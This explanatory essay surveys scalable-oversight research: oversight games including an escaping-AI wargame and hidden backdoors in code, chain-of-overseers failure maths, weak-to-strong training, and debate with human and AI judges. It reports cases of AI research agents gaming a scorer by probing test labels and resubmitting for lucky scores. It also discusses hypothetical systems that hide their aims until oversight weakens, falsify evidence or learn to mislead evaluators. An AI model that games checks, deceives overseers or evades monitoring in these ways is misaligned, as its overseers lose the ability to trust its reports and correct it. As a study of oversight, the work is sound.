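| Debate | A judge must tell which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly their enemy | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
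| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the side hiding it faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must spot and stop an AI's attempts to escape from a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Overseers in the other three games do better than chance, since random players almost never win them, but a monitor that fails nine times in ten is still too unreliable to depend on.

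These percentages are extrapolations. The models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two of them were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400 points, assuming that neither side would saturate and that the overseers would cross the gap in whatever number of steps worked best. The estimated success rates generally fall as the gap grows.

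The games are also artificial. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive during training might be better at it. A third model narrated the wargames and decided who had won, and it introduced the same invented scientist in 12% of them. The strongest player was the early-2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing hidden behaviour that worked but no better at concealing it from the reviewer, though newer models may well be different.

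I put more weight on the slopes than on the percentages. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than the systems they were overseeing. If that continued at much higher levels of ability, it would be good news for a long chain of overseers.

### From iterated amplification to nested oversight

The idea of crossing a large gap in small steps is older than these games. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for tasks too large for a person to do or judge. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and who would use it, gives each one to a copy of an AI model, and then combines the answers.

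The person and the copies together should do better than one copy alone, so developers train the model to imitate the whole team. The person then works with copies of the improved model, and developers train the model to imitate this stronger team. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work. By the end, if all goes well, the model approximates what an enormous team of people could do.

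This works only if a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a team that is 10% better gives the model something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a short program playing the person's part. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers. Depending on the puzzle, the program had to show how to split up 6,000 to 24,000 questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of right answers. But the program and model together were slightly less accurate on each harder level of question than the model alone was on the level below, because they needed several right answers from the model to produce one of their own. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles divide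 up neatly and that the experiment doesn't show whether people can divide up real problems.

Iterated amplification is mainly a training method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person working with the model inspects it whenever it changes. Nested oversight goes further by having AI systems do the overseeing, while people vouch only for the first system in the chain.

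Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that because each generation of AI can help control the next, "this process can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability". In a comment on Steven Byrnes's post *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that the argument works if each generation can make sure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. But he says it doesn't clearly work if each generation can only stop the next from causing a catastrophe, through monitoring, audits and other safeguards. His counterexample is a series of AI systems that hide their real aims and turn on people once their tasks are extremely hard for a human to oversee.

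Greenblatt is right that containing a system is different from being able to trust it. In the games, an overseer wins by catching or stopping a system that was trying to deceive it, which gives developers little reason to trust that system to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues' calculations for chains therefore assume that developers can turn a system that has lost the game into a trustworthy overseer.

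### How many steps?

In their model, a chain works only if every step works. If p₁ is the chance that the first overseer succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on, then

P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Shorter steps make each overseer more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more of them. Suppose that both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth one point on the task to either side. Let D be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage in points over a system of equal ability. Then

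P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

If an overseer has an advantage of 400 points and the total gap is also 400 points, a single step cancels the advantage and the overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer has a 76% chance, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. A third step lowers this to 56%.

For a gap of 800 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 25%. The most successful chain has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time.

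Adding more steps stops helping because even an overseer facing a system no stronger than itself fails 1 time in 11. With these numbers, steps of about 200 points are best for any large gap, and each additional 400 points of gap multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58. At a gap of 4,000 points, the chance is about 0.4%.

If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, a chain of them is less likely to succeed than a single step. For a 400-point gap, one overseer has a 9% chance of success, and two in a row have a 6% chance. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case, again with both slopes at 1.

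They would like safety standards for AI to be as quantitative as those for other dangerous technologies, and cite a US goal for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. To fail only 1 time in 10,000 across a single 400-point step, an overseer would need a 2,000-point advantage at equal ability. No overseer in the four games came close, since the lowest estimated failure rate was nearly one half.

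### Chains that never end

Engels and colleagues calculate results for particular gaps. They did not test the contrast below between bounded and unbounded gaps, which is derived from their product formula.

Let q₁ be the chance that the first step fails, q₂ the chance that the second fails if the first has succeeded, and so on. The chance that the first n steps all succeed is

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

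If the gap is bounded and the steps have a fixed size, the chain has a last step, so the whole chain has some chance of succeeding, though that chance may be as low as the 0.4% above. If the gap is unbounded, the chain never ends, and it has a positive chance of success only if the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite and no single step is certain to fail.

For example, if every step has a 1% chance of failing, the chain has a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. But if the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves at each step, the failure probabilities add up to only 2%, and the chain has about a 98% chance of never failing.

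Even if the failure rate falls at every step, the chain can still be certain to fail eventually. This happens if the rate is 1% at the first step, a half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third, and so on, because the sum of these rates grows without limit. Yet that chain has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps. Nobody is going to build a million generations of AI, so in practice the failure rates over the first few dozen steps matter much more than what happens eventually.

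The failure rate would halve at each step only if the overseer's Elo advantage grew by about 120 points each time. The advantage grows if overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee, as they did in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. If both sides gain equally, the failure rate stays the same, and if the systems gain more, as in Backdoor Code, it rises. Once overseers reach their ceiling at detecting deception, their advantage can't grow unless systems get worse at deceiving.

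A bounded gap doesn't make people safe for ever either, because developers may keep releasing new systems and have to oversee each of them. Engels and colleagues capture this with a "control half-life", the time after which there is an even chance that oversight has failed at least once:

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − q)

Here τ is the time between oversight attempts, and q is the chance that an attempt fails. With a new system every six months and a 1% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 34 years. Releasing systems half as often would double the half-life.

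### Shared failures

Testing each link of a chain separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong estimate if the failures have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an oversight method has a basic flaw and fails every time, and that otherwise it always works. Each step has a 1% chance of failure, so multiplying over 100 steps would give the chain a 37% chance of success, when its true chance is 99%.

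In this case, the common cause makes a long chain safer than it looks, but it can also make a good record misleading. If Greenblatt's deceptive systems all behave well until their work is too hard to oversee, 50 successful steps below that level give little reason to expect success on a 51st step that reaches it.

Shared failures are harmful when several systems check the same work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that this will be a greater problem with AI systems doing research than with human researchers, since AI systems often share training data and even parameters. It also predicts that training will remove the mistakes human reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to catch.

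Even correct results can lead to too much confidence if they are treated as independent evidence. If 20 copies of a model each run a study and conclude that a new system is safe, but every study relies on the same doubtful assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one study. According to a post version of the paper, debate and similar methods may not work for this kind of research because they have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

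### Repairing errors along the way

In the product formula, any failure is final. Real developers can sometimes discover that they trusted the wrong system, go back to an earlier one and try again.

Repairing failures could make a very large difference. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of turning a trustworthy overseer into an untrustworthy one, and that people have a 50% chance of discovering and repairing the problem at each later step. The chance that the current overseer is trustworthy then settles at about 98%. (In the long run, the untrustworthy share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%.) Without repairs, that chance would fall to 37% after 100 steps.

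*Trust Functions* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that correcting errors between steps helps. In a chain of language models learning strategy games, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, each model trained the next larger one on its own answers. With no correction, the largest model scored 39.1, barely better than the 38.1 it scored when it learned directly from the smallest. When a learned filter selected which of the teacher's answers to use at each step, the largest model scored 48.2, higher than when it was trained on the correct answers.

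This is encouraging, but the teachers were making honest mistakes. A deceptive overseer might produce errors that look exactly like its good answers, or interfere with the filter. Training the filters also took a large dataset from the chess website Lichess, and few of the judgments that matter for oversight have comparable data. People also can't undo a failure that does permanent damage, so repairs help most when each new system works under tight restrictions until people have had time to discover mistakes.

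### When could people rely on AI alignment researchers?

The most developed plan for a chain of this kind is to have AI systems research how to align their successors. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), where "MVP" stands for minimal viable product, Jan Leike proposed that the first system need only be aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, use the open internet or tell people everything it knew, so long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

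By 2026 he required more of the system. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says it should be as good as people at alignment research, and that people should trust it more than themselves to do the research well. He expects to be able to check this because researchers can still understand a human-level system's work in their own field. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, this system could too.

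In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with Daniel Filan, Leike explained that the first system would work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which would do the same for its successor, rather than start on superintelligence straight away. He also wanted tests that developers never use for training, so that a system couldn't just learn to pass them. One idea was to train two systems by different methods and have them check each other's answers. This should catch some of the errors that copies of one model would share, although two systems built from the same data may still miss the same errors.

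The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives conditions that people would have to meet:

- They must be able to evaluate the research, including research that they can't test by experiment or check with formal methods.
- They must prevent AI systems from scheming to undermine the research, or find a way to get good work out of them anyway.
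- They must invest enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob isn't clever enough to invent it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, as the capability gap grows, how good research looks becomes weaker evidence of how good it is, and people have to rely more on what they know about how developers trained the system and how it behaves elsewhere. A scheming system could falsify much of that evidence too.

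He doubts that splitting up the work will always solve this. A large team with no training in physics would probably fail to evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided it into small questions and listened to AI systems debate each one. But he thinks people could begin with research that experiments can test, and use the results to improve their methods for judging the rest. Anthropic took this approach in August 2026, when it automated work on reducing problems such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist. Success on those benchmarks is weaker evidence about harder tasks, where the developers would have to rely on human judgment.

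*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that AI companies are facing a problem of unknown difficulty and proposing to solve it with a technique nobody has used. Carlsmith's best answer is that building a trustworthy human-level researcher is no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence, so people who could do the second without help could also do the first. This is a good reason to prefer bootstrapping to building superintelligence directly, but it doesn't show that either will work. Carlsmith accepts that both may fail, in which case people would have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers first.

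If one AI researcher met Carlsmith's conditions, that also wouldn't mean people could stop overseeing the ones after it. He uses "hand-off" for the point when humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe, and he thinks people could still contribute even when the AI researchers were significantly better than humans. They could let the research proceed and step in only when they found a problem.

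Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Leike warned in 2022 that a system able to help with alignment research might speed up AI development even more than alignment, because the two involve much of the same work. Developers could then have the next, stronger system ready before anyone had finished checking the current one. If they skipped those checks, they would take one large step instead of several small ones. For the 800-point gap in the earlier example, that would cut the chance of success from 33% to 9%.

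## Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models

Each overseer in a chain has to improve a system more capable than itself, and so do people who retrain an AI that is better than they are. In experiments, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels often ends up better than the supervisor, although one might expect it to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

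Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. A small model stands in for people and a large one for a superhuman system. The researchers

1. train the small model on true answers, then have it label new examples, some of them wrongly;
2. train the large model on those labels;
3. train another copy of the large model on true answers, to see how well it could have done.

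The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75%, and the copy trained on true answers 80%. The PGR is then 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that training on the teacher's labels worked as well as training on true answers. Even at 1, the student in this example would get a fifth of the questions wrong.

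Burns and colleagues had reason to expect some success because the teacher doesn't have to teach the skill. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to show the model which representation to use.

### How recovery varied by task

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on a reward model's task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

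| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 across small gaps | PGR fell |
| Chatbot preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

A wider gap therefore helped on one kind of task and hurt on another. Results were worst on the task most like the training developers use to align models.

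Some changes to the training helped a lot. On language questions, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicted it. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, though it sometimes did harm when the gap between them was small. Training two models of intermediate size along the way, as in nested oversight, helped on chess, but only slightly on language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences.

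### Closer sizes and different mistakes

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested the effect of the size gap between teacher and student, using teachers that wrote whole answers instead of choosing labels. A student with 7 billion parameters gained much more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion, although the equal-size pairing had no gap in size.

The same study shows that weak teaching can make a student worse. Its students were finished chat models, whereas Burns and colleagues started from models with no such training. Imitating the unimproved answers of a 3-billion-parameter teacher cut one student's average win rate on two chat benchmarks from 35.2% to 23.4%, about the teacher's level. Another student fell from 26.5% to 14.1%, well below its teacher. The confidence method from 2023 didn't prevent this. The two students improved to 52.7% and 41.6%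 when the teacher was given some alignment training and then set to favour wording that this training had made more likely.

Size may matter less than whether the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase, which is a problem for chains of AI overseers. Human mistakes may differ more from an AI's, which would make people more useful teachers than their accuracy suggests.

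### Why a student can beat its teacher

If a teacher marks 20% of sums incorrectly and the errors are random, no rule predicts them, so a student looking for a rule that fits the labels will mostly find correct arithmetic. If the teacher always forgets to carry, the labels follow a simple wrong rule, and the student can learn that instead.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of learners, the student inherits only the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average error, but the student's error is twice as large with one group as with the other. So choosing the most accurate supervisors doesn't always produce the best student.

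Adding more weak labels can also make the student perform worse. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a teacher and student that are the same kind of model and learn in the same way. Even then the student can beat the teacher, but only if the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large. With too few labels the student learns little, and with too many it has enough information to copy the teacher's noise. If the student has greater capacity than the teacher, extra labels help in some cases. These results are for simple linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite research on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even though the student was still much more capable than the teacher.

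Burns and colleagues similarly found that when the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language questions, but finding that moment required the true answers.

In theory, a weak teacher doesn't always limit how good its student can become. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, again for a simple model, that a student's error can shrink at the best achievable rate as data grows, even when its teacher's error never falls to zero. This requires choosing the right student size and the right limit on how closely the student fits the labels.

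### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better training methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000.

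The nine agents each had their own workspace and a vague research direction, and they shared their findings and code. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated contradictory claims, without using labels. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this pattern, then adjusted the student so that its preference swapped when two answers swapped places. The method relies largely on what the student already knows, while the teacher's labels help to show which end of the pattern means "better".

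The methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Anthropic's researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the gain was half a point and not statistically significant. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because its preferences between answers gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

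The 0.97 figure is also somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score. Some abused this by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Others retrained from many random starting points and kept whichever result happened to score best. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but a person who couldn't follow the methods, or had no independent test, might have accepted them.

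### Ten alignment failures

In Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026, agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score. This measure differs from PGR, which compares the student with a model trained on true answers. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

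In most of these experiments, a strong system trained weaker ones. In one trial, however, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the capability gap between them was very small. An automated auditing tool measured the safety improvement, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

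They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

### People as the weak teachers

In nearly all of these experiments, another model stands in for the human supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) instead had people judge which of two blog posts a man had written, a task the model was far better at. People got about 60% right on test posts and only 53.8% on the examples they labelled for the model. Those labels didn't bring out the model's full ability, since it reached 80% with correct labels and did equally well with no human labels.

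The method without human labels searches for a set of answers that don't contradict each other, where the model can predict each answer from the rest. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant, which on average matched one trained on human labels but was worse at mathematics and coding.

People still have to tell a model what they want when it couldn't have worked that out for itself, because the method can only find ideas that already stand out to the model. When the researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

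### Without the answer key

Researchers need true answers to calculate PGR and to detect when a method has failed. People who train a system on questions they can't answer wouldn't know whether they had recovered 97% of the gap or none of it. Li and Cai describe two situations that look identical in all the unlabelled data, although the student is better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. A limited number of true answers can show which situation applies. For some tasks, people could get those answers by waiting for results or paying experts to check a few cases slowly.

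Human errors may also be easier for a student model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Suppose that raters mislabel 20% of answers, always by approving wrong answers that sound confident. A student that reports the truth agrees with 80% of the labels, while one that predicts the raters' judgments agrees with all of them, so training favours the second student. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on imperfect human approval led a model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses.

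The students in the standard experiments also had no reason to exploit their teachers' errors. A system with its own aims could behave well where its supervisors can check and differently elsewhere. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that models with conflicting training goals showed this kind of behaviour, and showed more of it as the capability gap grew.

Burns and colleagues point out another way their test may be too easy. Their student models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to train on. On the other hand, human supervisors have advantages over a tiny model, because they can look things up, ask each other for help, and leave a question unlabelled when they aren't sure.

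These experiments are good evidence that a supervisor can train a system more capable than itself, but much weaker evidence that people could train a system far more capable than they are. If the capability gap stops growing while people still judge somewhat better than chance, their labels may be enough to bring out abilities the system already has, but if it keeps growing, their labels on the hardest questions will approach random guesses.

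People could still label easy questions correctly, however capable the system became, and hope that the training carried over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach along with methods that use no labels. One version learned from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and then had to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. None of the methods worked reliably when something other than truth was more salient in the model. Most of the methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of by whether they were true, and a developer without the true answers could easily have mistaken the result for a lie detector.

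## Experiments with human and AI judges

People who can't label an AI system's answers on their own may be able to do so with another system's help. Experiments on this usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one system, which argues for a single answer.

In standard consultancy, researchers tell the system which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge who always believes the system therefore scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always believes it does as well as the system would alone. Open consultancy is a harder standard to beat and closer to how people use AI.

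Before 2025 the results were mixed. Julian Michael's team (2023) and Akbir Khan's team (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Khan's team also found that judges did worse with stronger consultants because they agreed with them more often. When Zachary Kenton's team (2024) let AI judges see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked, not from better checking. Gains of that kind may not carry over to large capability gaps, because a superhuman system's advantage usually won't be a document that people could understand if they were allowed to read it.

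### People judging debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's usual molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, took part in one of five conditions, and then chose again. In the debate condition, they read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

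Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single consultant made no clear difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate figures fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. Because the group started below 50%, random guessing would also have raised its accuracy by almost nine points.

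Combining judgments improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues regrouped the judgments they had already collected and took majority votes, which were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes got more weight. People who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

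Voting becomes expensive when each judge is only slightly better than chance. If judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, a little above one half, then the number of judges needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time is roughly

n ≈ 0.68 / (p − 0.5)²

The number of judges needed is about 120 at 57.6% accuracy and about 1,700 at 52%. If a growing capability gap pushed judges' accuracy below 50%, adding judges would make the majority vote less accurate.

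Debate was less useful to most of the AI judges, although they started with many more right answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
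| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. Gemma is a very small model, and after reading the debates it did no better than guessing. The researchers also told AI judges to adopt a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the other three large models.

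AI judges that discussed a debate tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

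### When one debater uses tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict the encouraging results about human judges. In the study, AI systems wrote 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had blamed most. In 64 of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on an early claim, padding the argument, adding jargon or slipping in logical fallacies. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

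The tricks shifted judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. A side that would otherwise have won half its debates would win about 59% of them. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself, though all four shifted judgments in the same direction. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random piece of jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. But they wrote the tricks into the prompts, and a system trained against human judges for a long time might find much better ones.

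Only 30% of people identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order looks like a bigger problem than the tricks, but it was fixed for each story. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and one pair may just have been harder.

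The two studies don't really conflict, because they made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, whereas Liu and colleagues, in the detective study, compared debates with and without tricks. The detective study had no consultancy condition and didn't ask for an answer before the debate, so it can't show whether debate helps. Debate could improve judgments on average and still reward manipulation. However, people in the first study finished 7.6 points above chance, and a trick worth 8.6 points would cancel that if only the dishonest debater used it. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks.

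### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In most real cases, a person reviewing an AI system's answer will have seen it and will believe the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Confirmation bias* with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people guessed an answer, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer. Seeing the chatbot's arguments for both answers helped people on the questions it got wrong, but not overall.

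In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Afterwards they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have taken support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, and the AI's was again 75%. A list of things to check, written by the same AI, didn't help.

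Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen one. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that human reviewers would be more useful as an independent check on the AI. Suppose that people are right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On questions with two possible answers, the answers they agree on will then be right 89% of the time. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but only if people reach their own answer before seeing the AI's.

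Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The 2026 debate study isn't such a test, because its consultants argued for assigned answers rather than choosing their own.

### Committing to an answer first

AI judges have a similar weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems with its extended reasoning switched off, judge its own answers, and then train on the ones it approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Models from other families approved many of the same wrong answers, and requiring approval from three different model families still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou also found a way to fix the weakness under some conditions.

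The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to work out the answer again for itself, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. It could see the proposed answer in both cases.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If s is the chance that the judge solves the problem independently, then

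P(judge accepts a wrong answer) ≤ 1 − s

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. A judge who can solve only 5% of problems has a limit of 95%, which is almost no protection, and will also reject about 95% of the right answers. On programming problems, committing first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

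This explains why writing down a guess didn't protect the people in the confirmation-bias experiments. Their first guesses were right only a little more than half the time, so they had good reason to abandon them. Committing to a guess first protects against carelessness and flattery when judges could have done the task themselves, but it can't solve the problem of a large capability gap.

### Critics and judges who check them

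When judges can't solve a problem, they may still be able to follow someone else's objection to a solution. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one model proposed an answer and argued for it, a copy of the same model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the answer was right. The experiments compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the judge read arguments only from the proposer.

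Adding the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from identifying wrong answers, which is more useful when developers train on the verdicts, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

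The gap in problem-solving ability between the two models didn't predict where critics would help. A critic helped on a set of logic puzzles of which the stronger model solved 62.5% and the judge solved 12.5%. On programming problems, a critic helped when the two models solved 74% and 65%, but not when they solved 65% and 52%. The generator–verifier gap didn't predict where critics helped either, since the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings.

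Critics helped when they could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone and the judge checked what they said. In the pairings where critics helped, reviewers found that judges had done their own checking for at least 78% of their correct verdicts. In one of the pairings where critics didn't help, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and it included only five pairings.

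A wider capability gap affects these conditions in opposite ways. A better critic has more to teach a weak judge, but its points are also harder for the judge to check, and the judge has more reason to take them on trust. Trusting the critic gives excellent results if it is honest but leaves the judge with no protection if it is dishonest.

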